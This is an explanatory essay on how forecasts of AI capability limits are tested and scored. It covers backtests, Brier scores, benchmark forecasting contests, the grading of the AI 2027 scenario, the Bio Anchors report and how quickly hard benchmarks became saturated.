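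The group adds that even if the distinction held, neglecting speculative risks would be a mistake. In early March 2020, some people dismissed the danger of a COVID-19 pandemic because it rested on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily outside China as inside it. This is only one example, and the group also mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, which came to nothing. But the COVID-19 example shows that a lack of proof is no reason to treat a risk as zero.

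For a single decision, a 10% risk justifies the same precaution whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from missing knowledge. If the precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss, it is worth taking, because the expected loss is $2 million. The type of uncertainty matters when there is time to learn more before deciding. If a $50,000 study could show whether the loss is coming, running the study and taking the precaution only if needed would cost $150,000 on average. No study could show this in advance if the loss depends on chance. For claims about training, waiting for an experiment makes sense only if the result will arrive before the capability does.

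Carlini responds to this uncertainty by keeping wide margins of error. In March 2025, he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if language models outperformed human experts at most economically useful mental tasks within three to five years, or if after five years they had only become cheaper and better in ordinary ways. He expected something in between. He believes that something fundamental will eventually prevent further exponential growth, but has "no earthly idea" what it will be.

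One example is the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget rose about fortyfold in seven years, then halved within a few years and never recovered. Someone extending the earlier trend might have expected a moon base soon after the 1969 landing.

Forecasts with wide margins of error still have to narrow as evidence arrives, so Carlini asks people who believe in a fundamental limit to write down now which achievement would change their minds. In about 2021, he was fairly certain that models trained to predict the next token would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs, and he gave up that view when they did. In his view, more models like GPT-4.5, which cost far more than earlier models and was only slightly better, would suggest a plateau, while models that learn successfully from the output of earlier models would suggest faster progress. Developers now routinely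 train models on the models' own highest-scoring attempts, which is some evidence for faster progress but doesn't show how far the method can go.

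## How are forecasts of limits tested, and how have they fared?

Carlini's advice to write predictions down in advance matters because anyone who already knows a result can find a method that would have predicted it. A correct forecast is better evidence for a method when the forecaster could not have known the outcome.

### From a good fit to a scored record

A close fit to past data is the weakest test, since adding another constant to a formula can only bring the curve closer to the points. The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons had passed only this test, and METR's later measurements were well above the curve's ceiling.

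A backtest is more demanding. The forecaster fits a curve to results up to 2023, for example, and compares its predictions for 2024 with the actual results. A curve that fits noise in the early data will usually fail. But the forecaster often knows the withheld results and can keep trying methods until one passes. If 20 worthless methods each have an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

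Registering a prediction before the result exists removes this freedom. The forecaster may still get lucky or choose only easy questions. The strongest test is therefore a series of registered predictions on questions someone else chose, scored by a rule fixed in advance.

### Scoring a probability

Suppose Ana gives a 10% chance that a model will score above 90% on a benchmark by the end of 2027, and Ben gives 60%. The next table shows their Brier scores (the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better).

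| Forecast | Brier score if a model passes 90% | Brier score if none does |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, 10% | (0.1 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.81 | (0.1 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.01 |
| Ben, 60% | (0.6 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.36 |

If the true chance is *q*, Ana's expected score is 0.01 + 0.80*q* and Ben's is 0.36 − 0.20*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 35%, halfway between their forecasts. Above that, Ben has the better expected score.

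The Brier score squares the difference between forecast and outcome so that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call such a rule proper. If the score were the plain difference, with lower scores better, someone who believed in a 60% chance would expect 0.48 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for claiming to be certain.

One question can't show who is the better forecaster. Even if the true chance is 60%, Ben will score worse than Ana 40% of the time. Over 20 independent questions of the same kind, his average would be worse than hers less than 1% of the time. But questions about AI benchmarks are rarely independent, since one new model can settle a dozen of them.

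Claims about ceilings are especially slow to test. Suppose a claimed limit holds for nine years and is broken in the tenth. A forecaster who gave it a 1% chance of being broken each year gets an average Brier score of 0.098 (lower is better). One who said 10% each year, the best constant forecast in hindsight, gets 0.090. So after ten years, the score barely separates a false claim of a ceiling from a good forecast. A logarithmic score penalizes misplaced confidence more, with averages of 0.47 and 0.33.

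### How far ahead can a backtest check a ceiling?

An unusually detailed backtest of fitted ceilings comes from Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They wanted to know how well a model could do a task if it had the best possible instructions. They collected many short instructions, such as "no filler words", added them to a prompt one at a time, and recorded the score after each addition. They then fitted the curve

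*y* = *a* − *b* × *k*<sup>−*c*</sup>

Here *y* is the score after *k* instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *a* is the asymptote. The constant *b* sets how far below the asymptote the curve starts, and *c* sets how fast it closes the gap. The backtest fitted the curve to the first few points on each of six benchmarks and predicted the rest, then did the same with a curve that approaches its asymptote exponentially.

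| Instructions ahead | Median error, power law | Median error, exponential approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 4–8 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 9 or more | 0.029 | 0.043 |

The two formulas predict the next few scores equally well and then diverge, so a backtest over a short distance can't show which one has the right asymptote. Some forecasts were also far worse than the median. A power law fitted to only five points once missed by 0.43.

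The fitted ceilings did much worse than these errors suggest. A later score exceeded the ceiling in 27% of the checks, and in 56% on one benchmark, although the method was supposed to limit this to 5%. On another benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems, the estimated ceiling was 0.480 even though the model had already scored 0.633. This happened because the fitting program allowed curves that fall.

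Spangher and colleagues then required every curve to rise and every ceiling to be at least as high as the best score so far. When curves were fitted to eight or more points, scores in the next eight steps exceeded the new ceilings only 2.4% of the time. But on five of the six benchmarks, the final ceiling equals the best score so far. The corrected method mostly predicts no improvement, which works for a while on curves that have already flattened.

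The group says its backtest supports only an estimate of the typical error, up to about nine steps ahead. It gives no such estimate for 50 further steps, let alone for the infinite number that an asymptote describes. The formula also assumes that the scores level off, so a good fit can't show that they do. The ceiling also depends on where the instructions come from. For one benchmark, the estimated number of useful instructions rose from 337 to 1,061 when a stronger model proposed them.

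Researchers test a ceiling more strictly when they measure far beyond the data used to fit it, and the same paper includes such a test. One model labels texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model sees the labelled texts and writes a rule meant to produce the same labels. The researchers then check how well the rule reproduces the first model's labels on new texts. They did this for 1,270 concepts with 14 models of up to 73 billion parameters.

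For 65 of the concepts, performance seemed to level off below a reference level based on simple rules that a program can check. The researchers then tested GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any of the 14 models, and its performance on all 65 concepts was still below that level. This is better evidence for a ceiling than any nine-step backtest, though it comes from one additional model.

Even so, it may be a ceiling only for present language models. Many of the 65 concepts, such as a comedian's voice, depend on social groups and identity. The researchers found studies of human agreement on 37 of the concepts, and people agreed moderately or strongly on 76% of those.

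### The MATH contest of 2021

Public forecasts of AI progress have mostly been about its pace, but a forecast that scores will stay low for years also implies a temporary limit. The best-known failure of this kind began in August 2021, when the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the forecasts with the results.

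When the forecasts were made, the best model scored 6.9% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems created by Jacob Steinhardt's group. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they expected 57.1% and the best model got about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Progress in recognising actions in videos was also somewhat faster than forecast, but progress on images altered to fool the model was somewhat slower.

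Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain part of the failure. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Its members, who worked without that limit, gave roughly a 75% chance that the best MATH score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

The size of the miss also depended on timing. Google published the 50.3% result, from its model Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous best was about 7%, so had the forecasts been due a day earlier, the same forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. One publication can abruptly change a yearly score, and a forecaster can get the trend right but the date wrong.

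Forecasts for the second year were better. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that he registered his own forecasts in July 2022. The MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, which fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the MMLU score fell at the 66th percentile of his distribution for that benchmark. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did, but Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

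Steinhardt had also published his reasons, so he could check his reasoning as well as his forecast. He had correctly expected gains from larger models, but had forgotten that developers would also train them on more text. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH using a tool that runs code, which the contest's rules did not allow. Someone who forecast "AI performance on MATH" without specifying the rules could have counted either this score or the one achieved under the contest's rules as the outcome.

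### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants answered forecasting questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

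The next table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
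| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, these forecasts give Brier scores of 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, close to the worst possible score of 1. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But all four rows reflect much the same improvement in language models, so they are not four separate mistakes.

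The same people were too optimistic about clean technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but they removed 0.01 million. So a general reluctance to expect technological change can't explain their errors about AI.

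Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such methods. For MATH, however, assuming no change would have produced very inaccurate forecasts.

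The institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so the record doesn't yet show whose opinion about the distant future of AI deserves more trust.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In a survey around the end of 2024, respondents predicted what the best benchmark scores would be a year later. Their median predictions were much closer to the outcomes, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

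| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

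On the four benchmarks scored in per cent, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by 40 points, or by 30 if it started from OpenAI's new results for o3. The forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench and OSWorld and overestimated them on SWE-bench Verified. They had far more evidence than the forecasters of 2021, who had seen only a few weak models attempt MATH.

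Longer-range forecasts have also been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, experts gave even odds that a model would score 55% on the easier FrontierMath problems by 2027. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier, so models have almost certainly passed 55% on the easier problems, and probably the 75% that the experts expected by 2030.

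The institute runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth round, in which members forecast METR's time horizon and the arrival of AGI. The median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The demanding definition of AGI required a system to outdo the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Nobody can score these dates for many years unless AGI comes early. The institute has nevertheless said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

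Time horizons have also grown faster than forecasts made only weeks earlier predicted. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes its author's mid-January forecast of the year-end horizon, which already looked clearly too low by early March.

### Grading a whole scenario

A scenario combines many predictions, and each can be right or wrong separately. The AI Futures Project's AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and become superhuman during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with events and estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario's, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

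The overall result was about 0.65. On SWE-bench Verified, the group had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

Faulty tests may explain part of the shortfall on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, just over a quarter of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. These problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84%, below the scenario's 85% and the survey's 88%. Models could still score higher if they had seen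 the problems in training, which OpenAI found had happened in some cases.

The overall figure of 0.65 depends on choices that the AI Futures Project made after the fact. The group averaged over categories of prediction because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, and it didn't want those to dominate. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph it had published, which contained an error.

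The graders also wrote the scenario. They gave their lowest mark to its forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them says the mark is low mostly because they changed their minds about how large the effect had been at the start. They had no reliable measurement of it, either at the start or when they graded the forecast. The same grader says revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario.

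Another prediction is nearly due. The group's model, set to the scenario's speed, gives an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In its November update, METR estimated the best models' horizon at about one working week, presumably at its usual 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is always shorter, so the forecast looks at least three times too high. METR's own 2025 forecast was too low on this measure.

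If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeover of AI research that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. Its members' own expected dates moved later during 2025, then slightly earlier by August 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). None of these dates has arrived, so the changes show only that the forecasters have revised their opinions.

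AI revenue beat one scenario's forecast but fell short of the figure in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that expects AGI by 2027. The essay sketched annualised AI revenue of about $100 billion. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) judged actual revenue to be well behind, with even the most generous estimate in March 2026 at about $60 billion.

### Biological anchors in retrospect

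A long-range forecast can also be tested before its date arrives, by checking its inputs. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world profoundly. It based the estimates on biological comparisons, such as how much computation a brain performs over a lifetime or how much evolution needed to produce one. The report then projected improvements in algorithms, chip prices and spending to estimate when someone could afford the training run. The median date was around 2052, but Schubert notes in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) that the choice of comparison and other assumptions could move it by several decades.

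Scott Alexander later compared the inputs to Cotra's forecast with what happened, in a retrospective that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. He found that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation, but had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

Such an error compounds quickly. Over ten years, growth of 30% a year multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 14, and growth of 200% a year multiplies it by 59,000. Suppose a training run needs 10<sup>10</sup> times today's effective compute, and the compute that developers can afford triples every year. Developers would reach that level in about 17 years with the slower algorithmic progress and in about ten and a half years with the faster.

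Cotra had taken her figure mainly from one study, which measured how much less compute developers needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By then, researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on that task. Later work found much faster progress on harder tasks, where there was more left to improve. Anyone who forecasts a limit from past efficiency gains faces the same problem of choosing the right task.

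In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested instead that if social pressure had favoured a respectable date, Cotra might have adjusted some other number to reach it. Another participant answered that no other study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, and that even rounding its result up would have left the forecast far too late. The first reader replied that Cotra had other options, since she later shortened her timelines through about five changes, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress. Outsiders can check the forecast's inputs more easily than they can judge her motives. The 2052 forecast remains unresolved, and people call it too late because they now expect transformative AI sooner.

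Schubert prefers to extend trends in what AI systems can do and in what customers pay for them, because this takes fewer assumptions than comparing the systems with brains. Yarrow Bouchard objected in the comments that extending a trend without explaining its cause is "mysticism", and that the same reasoning would imply that a driver who presses the accelerator will eventually exceed the speed of light.

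The track record supports extending trends over a few years and reasoning from causes over decades. In the 2022 tournament, extending the trend did at least as well as experts, but the questions covered at most three years. Over decades, a trend will probably reach some limit that its past doesn't show. Knowing the causes helps only if someone has measured them well. Cotra's model included the right causes, but one poor measurement was enough to make its predicted date wrong.

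### How quickly hard benchmarks filled up

Researchers designed three recent benchmarks (two ARC tests and FrontierMath Tier 4) to stay difficult for longer than their predecessors. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics. The ARC figures come from ARC Prize and Chollet and colleagues, and the FrontierMath figures come from Epoch AI and QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

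| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Change in the test or set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | None known |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | None known |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | – | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Uses features that OpenAI designed |
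| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 50 problems at first, 43 after corrections |

A harness is the program that connects a model to a test and manages what the model can remember. On the same day, one model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, so the difference doesn't reflect progress over time. ARC Prize treats the lower score as comparable with earlier results. By that score, the test is not yet saturated, although the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% took less than six months.

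The corrections to FrontierMath matter less. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, across every tier. Even if the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the early score would have been only about 9% on the valid problems.

These results refute any claim that models would stay near their early scores on these tests. But they are not evidence that ability has no limit, because a model whose limit was just above the hardest question would get the same full marks as a model with no limit.

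The choice of benchmarks also makes steady progress look more general than it is. Researchers build new tests from tasks that current models fail and replace them once models succeed, so the charts mostly show rising scores. The tests need answers that a program can check, so they leave out the kind of judgment that METR found models were much weaker at.

Saturation provides even less information about abilities beyond those of people. People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, and somebody had to solve each FrontierMath problem before it could be included. A model with a perfect score on both would have matched what people had already done. To find out how much further it could go, researchers would have to give it problems nobody has solved.
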